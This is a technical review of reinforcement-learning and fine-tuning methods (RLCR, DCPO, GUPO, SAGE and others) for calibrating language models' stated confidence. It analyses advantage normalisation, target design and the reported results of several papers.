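When confidence lies between 0 and 1, its covariance with correctness can't exceed the variance of correctness, so the variance minus the covariance is never negative. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.9 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.86, which is 0.26 too high. If its accuracy rises to 70% and it states the same confidences, its average confidence rises only to 0.87, so the better answers improve calibration by shrinking the gap to 0.17.

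The conflict exists if the target stays fixed while accuracy improves, but RLCR's target is the outcome of each answer. Its Brier term works against accuracy only when the stated confidence is below 0.5. An overconfident model rarely states confidence that low, so if the conflict explains a loss of accuracy under RLCR, it more likely does so later in training, once the model has learned to state low confidence on hard questions.

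The paper motivates its argument with a measurement on Qwen3-8B. During correctness-only training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counted only in overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper describes this as a test on AIME 2024, but its main results list the same two error values as averages over five benchmarks, for confidence computed from token probabilities. The reported rise in confidence was therefore probably in token probabilities, not in confidence that the model wrote.

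For stated confidence, the same measure of overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363, and ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, as accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. The model was still badly overconfident, but these figures don't show that correctness-only training made its stated confidence less calibrated.

### Separate advantages for separate tokens

DCPO's remedy is to split each response at a marker between the answer and the confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage Aʳ based on correctness, and those after it get an advantage Aᶜ based on the distance between the stated confidence and its target. Each advantage has its own mean and standard deviation within the group. Training maximizes

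(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) [ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ Aʳᵢ + Σₖ ρᵢₖ Aᶜᵢ ]

where j runs over the reasoning and answer tokens of response i, k runs over its confidence tokens, |oᵢ| is its length, and ρ is the clipped ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The loss is the same expression with a minus sign.

In the table above, this gives a positive advantage to a stated confidence of 0.1 after a wrong answer and a negative advantage to 0.3 after a right one. The separation is incomplete because all the tokens depend on the same model weights, so an update to the confidence tokens can still change how the model reasons. However, the confidence reward no longer favours one line of reasoning over another.

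In the paper's ablation, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across five mathematics benchmarks. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR also uses one reward for the whole response, and its accuracy in the same tests was similar to that variant's, at 56.5%, but its ECE was 0.139, only slightly worse than DCPO's. Joint training therefore doesn't by itself cause an ECE of 0.258. Something else about the variant without the separation must contribute, such as how it combines absolute error with the correctness reward.

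How much accuracy RLCR lost depends on the baseline. Asking the correctness-only model to state a confidence lowered its own accuracy by three points:

| Benchmark | Correctness only, no confidence requested | Correctness only, confidence requested | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
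| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

When both models were given the same request for a confidence, RLCR was more accurate than the correctness-only model on three benchmarks and less accurate only on the two AIME sets. Each AIME set has 30 problems with four answers per problem, so the 7.2-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to about nine answers. However, the correctness-only model had not trained with this request, while RLCR had and should have adapted to it. DCPO also trained with it and was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR.

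RLCR also lost accuracy on other models. On Qwen3-14B, it was less accurate than correctness-only training on all five benchmarks, averaging 59.8% compared with 64.3%. DCPO averaged 64.5%. On MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 28.8% for RLCR, 36.3% for correctness-only training and 36.5% for DCPO. In these experiments, separation improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy. Calibration differed much less, with an average ECE on Qwen3-14B of 0.140 for RLCR and 0.135 for DCPO.

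### Joint training that kept its accuracy

Tan and colleagues found much smaller accuracy losses under the same joint reward. Across their four datasets, split by difficulty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was at most 2.1 percentage points less accurate than after correctness-only training. The largest losses were on DeepMath-103K, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points on BigMath and 0.7 points on HotpotQA.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

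- **Models.** Tan and colleagues used models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, while the DCPO experiments used 8 and 14 billion.
- **Baseline.** Their correctness-only models also stated a confidence during training, so the request itself can't explain a difference in accuracy.
- **Test questions.** They tested on held-out questions from the datasets used for training, usually with 16 answers per question. The DCPO tests used separate competition problems.
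- **Update.** They did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives every token equal weight, for most models, and a different variant called DAPO for Gemma.

The last difference may matter most. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and half state a confidence of 0.9 while the other half state 0.8. With a correctness-only reward, this group provides no learning signal. Under RLCR, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.64, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1. Each advantage applies to every token in its answer, so the update strengthens some wrong lines of reasoning and weakens others only because of the confidence stated at the end. Without the division, the advantages would be only −0.085 and +0.085.

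The same thing happens when every answer in a group is right. DCPO's masking keeps this noise out of the reasoning tokens, and Tan and colleagues' update reduces it. This could explain why both methods preserved accuracy, but neither paper tests that explanation by changing only the division.

### Fixing the answer before training the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues go further than masking. They fix the answer first and train only the confidence that follows it. Because the reward can't favour one answer over another, they don't need to add a bonus for correctness.

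The weights are still shared, so this does not guarantee that the answers stay the same, but in practice accuracy changed little. Across four more models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points (Llama-3.1-8B) and rose by at most 1.4 (Gemma-2-9B). The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.9 points either way.

The drawback is that this training can't improve the answers. It also can't teach the model to reason in a way that would expose its mistakes, because the reward doesn't update the reasoning. Improving the answers as well as the confidence statements requires a separate training stage.

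### GUPO

Shi and colleagues train on their disagreement targets with Group-Uncertainty Preference Optimization (GUPO). GUPO also updates only the uncertainty statement, but it replaces the advantage with positive weights.

1. The model writes K responses to a question. Response i has reasoning and an answer zᵢ, followed by a statement vᵢ of its uncertainty uᵢ.
2. Each statement gets a reward rᵢ = −(uᵢ − t)², where t is the question's target.
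3. A softmax turns the rewards into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

4. Training minimizes the loss

−Σᵢ wᵢ log π(vᵢ | x, zᵢ)

where x is the question and π is the probability that the model gives to the statement. The gradient treats the weights as constants.

This amounts to weighted imitation, in which the model learns to repeat its own statements, with more weight on the better ones. The temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. At a very low T, nearly all the weight goes to the best statement in the group, while at a very high T every statement gets a weight of about 1/K. Equal weights change nothing on average, because the statements were sampled from the model's own probabilities, so the model learns only from the differences between the weights.

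### How the size of the reward affects learning

Suppose the target uncertainty is 0.1 and a group contains two statements, 0.1 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0 and −0.04. GRPO subtracts the mean, −0.02, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.02, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Multiplying both rewards by five, or dividing them by a hundred, would give the same advantages.

GUPO has no such division. At T = 1, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the perfect statement counts only 4% more than the other. To compare the two methods, we can rescale GUPO's weights to average 1 and then subtract 1. The result plays the same role as an advantage.

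| Update | Signal for 0.1 and 0.3 | Signal with rewards five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| GRPO without the division | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.10 and −0.10 |
| GUPO, T = 1 | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.10 and −0.10 |
| GUPO, T = 0.1 | +0.20 and −0.20 | +0.76 and −0.76 |
| GUPO, T = 0.01 | +0.96 and −0.96 | +1.00 and −1.00 |

At T = 1, GUPO behaves almost exactly like GRPO without the division. Even the worst possible statement, an uncertainty of 1 when the target is 0, would have 37% of the weight of a perfect one.

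A small signal does not necessarily slow learning, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, but the signal has to stand out from the noise. GRPO without the division subtracts the mean reward, so when the rewards are nearly equal, the noise shrinks along with the signal. GUPO subtracts nothing, so at T = 1 about 98% of each weight in this example reinforces whatever statements the model happened to sample, and that noise does not shrink with the signal.

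Reward size also matters for PPO if the implementation doesn't normalize advantages. Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiplied the reward by five to increase its spread when they trained on questions with several answers. This would have had no effect under GRPO.

GRPO's insensitivity to reward size causes a problem of its own, which Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained models to predict the probability of an event, using a logarithmic reward and scoring every prediction in a group against the same observed outcome. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7 and the predictions are 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 prediction earns 0.25 more than the 0.7 prediction. If it doesn't, the 0.9 prediction earns 1.10 less. On average the 0.9 prediction earns 0.15 less, so the model should learn to state 0.7.

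Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences equal to 2. A prediction of 0.9 then scores 2 higher in 70% of cases and 2 lower in 30%, so its average is higher. The division removes the information that a confident mistake is worse than a cautious success. In this two-prediction example, the same would happen with squared error, and the model would learn to move its stated confidence towards 0 or 1, as it does under absolute error with hard targets.

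In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with known probabilities, the policy trained with GRPO learned to state the highest available value for events more likely than not and the lowest for the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of rewards and 0.005 for PPO. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off or altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.036 without the division and 0.038 with PPO.

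The bias is weaker when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because their rewards are divided by the same standard deviation. But the division still gives extra influence to questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If all the answers in a group are right, and half state 0.9 while half state 0.8, RLCR's advantage is 2 higher for 0.9 than for 0.8. If half the answers at each confidence are wrong, the advantage for 0.9 is only 0.04 higher after a right answer and 0.20 lower after a wrong one. A soft target shared by the whole group avoids the reversal on a single question. If the target is 0.7, stating 0.7 always earns a higher reward than stating 0.9.

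For GUPO, the temperature T determines how much of this applies, but Shi and colleagues' paper doesn't give its value. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for sampling responses during training, which is a different setting. The value of T may be in their public code.

The value of T matters because training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with a coefficient of 0.1. If T is 1, the best balance between the reward and this penalty would raise the odds of stating 0.1 rather than 0.3 by a factor of only about 1.5, so a model that began by stating 0.3 ten times as often as 0.1 would still state it nearly seven times as often. If T is 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 55.

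Training was also very short. The MATH-500 run used 400 training questions for 0.3 epochs, with a learning rate of one millionth and batches of 16, which gives seven or eight updates. Yet for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the gap between the average stated uncertainty and the average target fell from 0.526 to 0.021. It is hard to see how so few updates could do this, especially at T = 1. Before GUPO, the model had supervised training on the output format, which may have changed its stated uncertainty. The published comparison starts from the model before either stage, so it does not show how much of the change came from GUPO.

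## Over-separated targets and the loss of a usable scale

SAGE's cross-answer floor c sets how much similarity its target assigns to two different answers. Shi and colleagues argue that the floor must be above zero, because hard separation leaves the model without a usable scale. Their main evidence comes from MATH-500, where the model trained at c = 0 stated an average uncertainty of 0.000 and the rank correlation could not be computed. After training at c = 0.8, the model stated an average uncertainty of 0.347, with a rank correlation of 0.463.

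Shi and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GUPO, using a single random seed and targets computed from the same 20 responses per question. The trained model answered each validation question once. MATH-500 provided 400 training and 100 validation questions, TriviaQA provided 1,600 and 400, and MMLU-Pro provided 3,200 and 800.

### What the reported scores measure

The paper's Brier scores and ECE compare stated uncertainty with the group's target, whereas these metrics normally compare stated confidence with correctness. The run at c = 0 shows this. Its model stated zero uncertainty on essentially every question, so a Brier score against correctness would equal its error rate. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 35 of 80 answers were wrong, so the error rate on the 100 validation questions was at least 0.35, but the reported Brier score is 0.083.

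The reported ECE for this run is 0.178. If every stated value is 0, all the answers fall in one bin and ECE equals the average target. The paper gives the average target at c = 0 as 0.193, so the published target statistics probably include questions outside the validation set.

A Brier score of 0.020 at c = 0.8 means that the stated uncertainty was typically within about 0.14 of a measure of disagreement. The score does not directly measure how often the answers were right.

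The paper also reports three accuracy figures, @80, @60 and @50, which it defines as the accuracy of answers with confidence above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. At c = 0 every answer has the same confidence, so the three figures would be equal under this definition, but they are 0.562, 0.567 and 0.600. They are consistent with a different definition, the accuracy of the 80, 60 and 50 most confident answers out of 100. Each of these figures for MATH-500 matches a whole number of correct answers out of 80, 60 or 50, such as 49 of 80, 43 of 60 and 37 of 50 at c = 0.8.

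These accuracies are the paper's most useful results because they depend on correctness and mean the same thing whichever target the model trained on. The paper says its rank correlation also measures whether lower uncertainty goes with higher correctness. However, it also describes its Brier score and ECE as comparisons with empirical reliability, which the figures at c = 0 contradict, so the rank correlation may use the group's target too.

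### Four targets on three benchmarks

The table gives the rank correlation and the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers. "Kernel entropy" is the version based on text embeddings, which is the same as SAGE at c = 1.

| Target | MATH-500 correlation | MATH-500 accuracy | TriviaQA correlation | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU-Pro correlation | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
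| One minus the most common answer's share | 0.515 | 70% | 0.296 | 54% | 0.210 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.426 | 72% | 0.404 | 54% | 0.090 | 18% |
| Kernel entropy | 0.451 | 72% | 0.268 | 52% | −0.010 | 18% |
| SAGE, c = 0.8 | 0.463 | 74% | 0.617 | 65% | 0.572 | 57% |

SAGE also has the lowest Brier score on all three benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for the method. If the paper scored each model against its own target, as it did in the runs with different values of c, the scores measure different things. If it scored them all against SAGE's target, the model trained on that target had an advantage.

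On MATH-500 the four targets are hard to tell apart. SAGE has two more correct answers than kernel entropy among the 80 most confident answers, and one more among both the 60 and the 50 most confident. A supervised fine-tuning baseline performs as well, with 50, 42 and 37 correct answers and a rank correlation of 0.500. Before training, the model had 33 correct answers in its most confident half, four fewer than with SAGE.

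With 100 questions, a rank correlation of 0.463 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The paper's text also gives 0.513 for what should be the same result, along with slightly different Brier and calibration figures. If those figures came from another run, the variation between runs is as large as the differences between targets.

The evidence for SAGE is stronger on TriviaQA, though it still comes from one run per target. With SAGE, 130 of the 200 answers in the most confident half were right, compared with 108 for semantic entropy, and the rank correlation was 0.617 compared with 0.404.

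SAGE's lead is largest on MMLU-Pro, but the runs there don't seem to cover the same questions. The other three targets' accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 80, 60 or 50, as they would with 100 questions. SAGE's accuracy of 0.512 on its most confident 60% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 60, but its accuracies would fit 400 or 800 questions.

The overall accuracies don't match either. With SAGE, 41.2% of the most confident four-fifths of answers were right, so at least 33% of all its answers were right. With kernel entropy, only 13 of the most confident 80 were right, so it could reach 33% overall only if all 20 of its least confident answers were right, which is very unlikely. Part of the gap between 57% and 18% must come from easier questions or better answers, not from a better ranking.

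Shi and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH-500 and got similar rank correlations, 0.440 and 0.485. Of the 80 most confident answers, 49 were right for the smallest model, 50 for the middle one and 45 for the largest. They say they evaluated all methods on the same pool of sampled answers. If the three model sizes also shared that pool, that would explain why the largest model did no better than the others. But the accuracies would then show only whether stated uncertainty tracks the difficulty of a question, not whether a model can spot an error in its own answer.

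### The sweep of the cross-answer floor

The argument about scale rests mainly on eleven MATH-500 runs with different values of c, eight of which are shown in the table. The last column is the target's variance, which is the Brier score a model would get by always stating the average target.

| c | Mean target | Standard deviation of target | Mean stated value | Rank correlation | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
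|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.239 | 0.000 | none | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.022 | 0.333 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 0.4 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.411 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.197 | 0.164 | 0.524 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 0.6 | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.430 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 | 0.377 | 0.162 | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.420 | 0.155 | 0.427 | 0.466 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
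| 1 | 0.470 | 0.154 | 0.497 | 0.451 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the result at c = 0 to a collapse of the target's scale. They argue that hard separation pushes different answers so far apart that the targets no longer cover a range the model can learn from. A soft floor keeps some similarity between different answers, which preserves the scale.

The model's stated confidence changes a lot across the sweep, but much of the fall in the Brier score comes from the targets. As c rises, the targets vary less and become easier to match, so the score of a constant prediction also falls, from 0.057 to 0.024. At c = 0.8, the trained model scores 0.020, about a quarter lower than the constant prediction's 0.026. This comparison is approximate because the target statistics may cover a different set of questions.

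Up to c = 0.4, the trained model does worse than the constant. For c = 0, we can make the comparison using the validation questions alone. If every stated value was 0, the average squared target was 0.083 and the average target was 0.178, so the targets had a variance of 0.051, which is the score the model would have received by always stating 0.178.

Accuracy gives little reason to prefer one soft floor over another. For c = 0.4 and above, the most confident half of the answers contains 34 to 37 correct answers out of 50, with no clear trend as c increases. At c = 0 it contains 30, but the choice of "most confident" answers is arbitrary there because every stated value is the same.

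### Hard separation did not narrow the targets

The targets at c = 0 have a standard deviation of 0.239, the largest in the sweep, compared with 0.162 at c = 0.8. This is evidence against hard separation having compressed the scale, which should have made them vary less than the others. Their mean is lower, at 0.193 compared with 0.377 at c = 0.8.

The four-target comparison is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Semantic entropy and the most-common-answer measure both count different answers as completely dissimilar. Yet the models trained on them had rank correlations of 0.426 and 0.515 on MATH-500, so their confidence had not collapsed to a single value.

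When values can't be below 0 and their standard deviation is larger than their mean, most are usually close to 0 and a few are much higher. A low mean target might still do harm, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model stated 0. Under squared error, a model that couldn't tell the questions apart should state the average target, 0.19.

One possible explanation involves GUPO's temperature T, whose value the paper doesn't give. Suppose 60% of the targets are 0 and 40% are 0.48, for a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.24, very close to the reported figures. Suppose also that the model can't tell the questions apart and each group contains some statements of 0 and some of 0.2.

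- Stating 0.2 has the lower average squared error, 0.055 compared with 0.092. At a high temperature, the weights depend almost linearly on the rewards, so training slowly favours 0.2.
- At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight in each group goes to the statement closest to the target, however small its advantage. That is 0 in 60% of groups, so the model learns to state 0 about 60% of the time. If it always writes its likeliest value during evaluation, it will state 0 on every question.

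The rest of the sweep fits this reading. At low c, the targets have a low mean and a large spread, and the model's stated confidence is much lower than the average target (0.065 compared with 0.228 at c = 0.3). As the mean rises and the spread shrinks, the gap closes. But the paper doesn't report how the confidence statements were chosen during evaluation. With only one seed, the result at c = 0 could also be a training accident. A direct test would keep the ranking and spread of the c = 0 targets, shift their mean to 0.377, and train with several seeds.

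### The reported means run the wrong way

The theorem of Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues implies that SAGE's formula can't produce a mean target that rises with c. A more direct proof also gives the shape of the curve.

1. With SAGE's settings, the density matrix changes along a straight line as c rises. Entries that link two responses with the same answer stay fixed, while entries that link different answers are proportional to c.
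2. Von Neumann entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of two density matrices has at least the average of their entropies. So if we plot entropy against c, the curve never bends upwards.
3. Suppose the responses contain two different answers. Reversing the sign of every entry that links different answers leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and so leaves the entropy unchanged. Averaging the original matrix with the sign-reversed one cancels those entries, which gives the matrix for c = 0. By concavity, the entropy at c = 0 is therefore at least as high as at any other c. With more than two answers, we can repeat this step for each answer in turn.
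4. A concave curve that is highest at c = 0 can only stay level or fall as c rises, and any fall becomes steeper.

If 20 responses are split evenly between two answers and every pair has a text similarity of 0.5, 18 of the eigenvalues are 0.025 regardless of the floor c. The other two are (5.5 + 5c)/20 and (5.5 − 5c)/20.

| c | The two eigenvalues that change | Entropy divided by log 20 | One minus this | Reported mean target |
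|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 and 0.275 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 and 0.175 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.475 and 0.075 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.525 and 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The reported means also have the wrong curvature for uncertainty. They rise by 0.005 between c = 0 and c = 0.1, and by 0.050 between c = 0.9 and c = 1. One minus the entropy should rise this way, slowly at first and then faster, so the numbers labelled as uncertainty may be confidence.

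Another figure suggests that the stated values are confidences rather than uncertainties. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average stated value was 0.526 away from the average target at c = 0.8. The average target was about 0.37, so the average stated value must have been about 0.9. If that were an uncertainty, the untrained model would have been extremely doubtful of its answers, and training would have made it more confident. But the paper presents its method as a way to reduce overconfidence. One would expect an untrained model to state a confidence of 0.9, and training would then have lowered it.

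At c = 0.8, accuracy rises from 61% to 74% as the most confident group shrinks from 80 answers to 50. This is evidence against a sign error in the targets alone, which would have reversed the ranking and tended to make accuracy fall. The targets, the stated values and the evaluation would all have to use confidence but call it uncertainty. The paper's text and formulas consistently describe uncertainty, so whether such a mix-up occurred remains open. The public code might settle it.

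If the scale is reversed, the model trained at c = 0 stated zero confidence on every question rather than zero uncertainty. Hard separation would then have made the targets too uncertain, with an average entropy of about 0.81. The point about spread would still hold, because subtracting every value from one leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

### Training on targets at one end or both ends

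Supervised training provides a clearer case of targets that leave a model without a usable scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to answer TriviaQA questions and give a confidence percentage after each answer. For each of 2,000 training questions, the model gave ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the number of correct answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This target is a success rate, although the paper calls it self-consistency.

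Very few questions had intermediate success rates:

| Right answers out of ten | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 36.5% |
| 1 to 9 | 308 | 15.4% |
| 10 | 963 | 48.2% |

Targets for 84.6% of the questions were at one end of the scale or the other. Cacioli had preregistered a plan to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This filter removed nearly every question with a low target. Of the 1,107 questions it kept, 87% had a target of 95%.

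The filtered training failed. On 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of answers with confidence at the top of the scale rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. Under the plan, the experiment should have stopped there.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which the plan had not included, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With the same targets shuffled at random between questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain did not come merely from learning the format. The study estimates the gain at 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), which is smaller than the 0.220 rise in the reported AUROC, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

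The trained model used only the two ends of the scale:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The paper doesn't report calibration scores, but they follow from this table. The ECE is about 0.18. The Brier score is about 0.21, better than the 0.25 a constant confidence would get. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would reduce the ECE to almost zero and the Brier score to about 0.175, while AUROC would stay at 0.774. Two confidence values can therefore be well calibrated and useful, though they can't distinguish a question the model gets right half the time from one it nearly always gets right. Cacioli found no reliable improvement in ranking within each group of easy, medium and hard questions.

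Accuracy did not hold up with the filter either. It fell from 57.2% to 49.6% with the filter and to 49.7% without it, so wrong answers in the training data were probably not the cause. The AUROC of 0.774 was therefore measured on answers somewhat different from the original model's, and it comes from one model and one seed.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the trained model wrote its answers in a different format, so reading them required a different program.

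The two-value output is partly a result of the training method. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate the numbers in its training data, not to state their average, and the greedy decoding used in the evaluation then picks the more likely number.

A model trained with reinforcement learning on targets of 0 and 1 can still express more than two levels of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B used an average of about 16 different confidence values per mathematics benchmark after RLCR, although the three most common accounted for 68% of responses.

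### Three conditions often called collapse

"Collapse" can refer to targets near one end of the scale, targets at both ends, or a model that ignores informative targets. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the error of the best constant prediction helps tell them apart.

**Targets near one end.** Suppose 95 of 100 questions have a target of 0.95 and the other five have a target of 0.5. Always stating 0.93 gives an average squared error of only about 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing by learning which five questions are different. Cacioli's filtered data were like this. The remedy is to put questions with other targets back into the training data, since changing the reward would not help when the targets hardly vary.

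Suppose instead that half of the targets are 0.05 and half are 0.95. The best constant confidence, 0.5, now has an average squared error of 0.20, so the model can gain a lot by telling the questions apart. It has little chance to learn the middle of the scale, but it can learn to separate easy questions from hard ones, as in Cacioli's unfiltered run. Calling this a collapse is misleading if the model gets most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

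Wang and colleagues faced the same problem, since most of their mixed targets were exactly 0 or 1. From about 1.8 million sampled responses, they built a fine-tuning set with 349 examples for each of 100 target values. Training on this balanced set teaches the model to use the whole scale, but the set no longer reflects how often each target occurs. On GSM8K, a set of easy maths problems that the model gets right about 94% of the time, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306 after this fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with the RLCR reward then lowered it to 0.028.

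Training can fail to find a better policy even when one exists and the targets are varied and informative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward and 32 responses per question. In the longest run (437 steps), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy in successive parts of the run varied between 69% and 81%. Supervised training from the same starting model reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031.

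In that run, the model stated somewhat higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.75. But its overall level of confidence hardly changed, even though the reward penalized that level. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned and concludes only that calibration did not emerge easily in its setting. Different targets would probably not have helped, because the targets for right and wrong answers were already as far apart as possible.

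The SAGE run at c = 0 has features of two of these conditions. Its low mean suggests that many targets were near one end. But the targets varied more than at any other floor, and the model did worse than a constant prediction would have. So the failure came at least partly from how training turned the targets into stated values, and the standard deviations rule out compression as the cause.

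## Why stated confidence bunches on a few values during training

Even with good targets, a model may still use only a few confidence values after training. Reinforcement learning rewards only the values the model states, so a model that starts with a handful of high values has little chance to learn what reward a low one would get. Wang and colleagues attribute persistent overconfidence to this starting distribution.

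### Where models start

One study sampled ten responses to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. In all three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same pattern in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On factual and mathematical questions, 13,121 of 15,000 responses stated a confidence of 90 or more on a 0–100 scale.

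Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, DCPO and CoCA (a method that asks for the confidence before the answer). ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the models matched their confidence to their average accuracy by moving between a few dominant values, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their test results don't fully support that conclusion. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.72 before training and 0.82 after RLCR. The training procedure may explain why the training curves differ from these results. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so if the curves come from the remaining groups, they leave out the questions that are easiest to tell apart.

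The evidence is stronger on hard benchmarks. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath (university-level science and mathematics problems) than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. AUROC on MinervaMath barely changed, from 0.61 before training to 0.62 after.

### Why a rare value grows slowly

Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model then chooses among K confidence values. It states value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, given by a softmax over the scores ηᵢ. With the Brier reward, the expected reward for cᵢ is uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)².

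1. The average reward is J = Σ πᵢuᵢ.
2. Raising ηᵢ makes cᵢ more likely and every other value less likely. Adding up these effects gives ∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J).
3. The difference uᵢ − J is at most Δ, the gap between the best and worst expected rewards, and Δ is at most 1. The gradient for cᵢ is therefore never larger than πᵢ.
4. Suppose one value has probability 1 − ε. Its expected reward differs from J by at most εΔ, because the other values make up only ε of the average. Its own gradient is then at most (1 − ε)εΔ, and the gradients of all the others add up to at most εΔ. The total is less than 2ε.

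In this example, an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.3. The table gives the gradient for 0.3 and the time that steady gradient ascent on the two scores would take to make both values equally likely, relative to the time needed from a starting probability of 5%.

| Probability of stating 0.3 | Gradient for 0.3 | Relative time to an even split |
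|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 41 |

The reward favours 0.3 equally strongly in every row, but the model is slow to learn this if it rarely states 0.3. This fits the TriviaQA run in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, where average confidence barely moved over 437 steps.

The 2ε bound is too loose to be informative for most of Wang and colleagues' own runs, though. After RLCR, the most common value accounted for only 33% of responses on the mathematics benchmarks, so ε is 0.67 and the bound is 1.34, which is too large to rule anything out. The result for individual values applies more directly, because these models spread their responses over several high values and rarely sampled low ones.

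The proof also treats each answer separately. In a real model, an update on one question changes the confidence stated on others, which may help or hinder the spread of a rare value.

A model's expected Brier score is worse if it never states a confidence near the probability that its answer is correct. If that probability is 0.3 and the lowest confidence the model ever states is 0.8, its expected score is at least 0.21 + 0.5², or 0.46, compared with 0.21 for stating 0.3.

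### A group of eight responses

Suppose the model states its dominant value, 0.95, with probability 0.95, so ε = 0.05. In about two-thirds of groups of eight, every response then states 0.95 (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If the whole group shares one target, such as the success rate, the model learns nothing about its confidence from these groups.

Under RLCR, each response has its own outcome, so a group whose responses all state 0.95 still produces an update if some answers are right and others are wrong. But the group contains no other confidence value to compare with 0.95.

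If one response in the group states 0.3 and gets a higher reward than the other seven, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this rare success a large weight, but has no such effect in groups where 0.3 doesn't appear. A group is even less likely to contain a value close to p if the remaining 5% is spread over many values. If each response has a 1% chance of stating such a value, only 8% of groups contain one.

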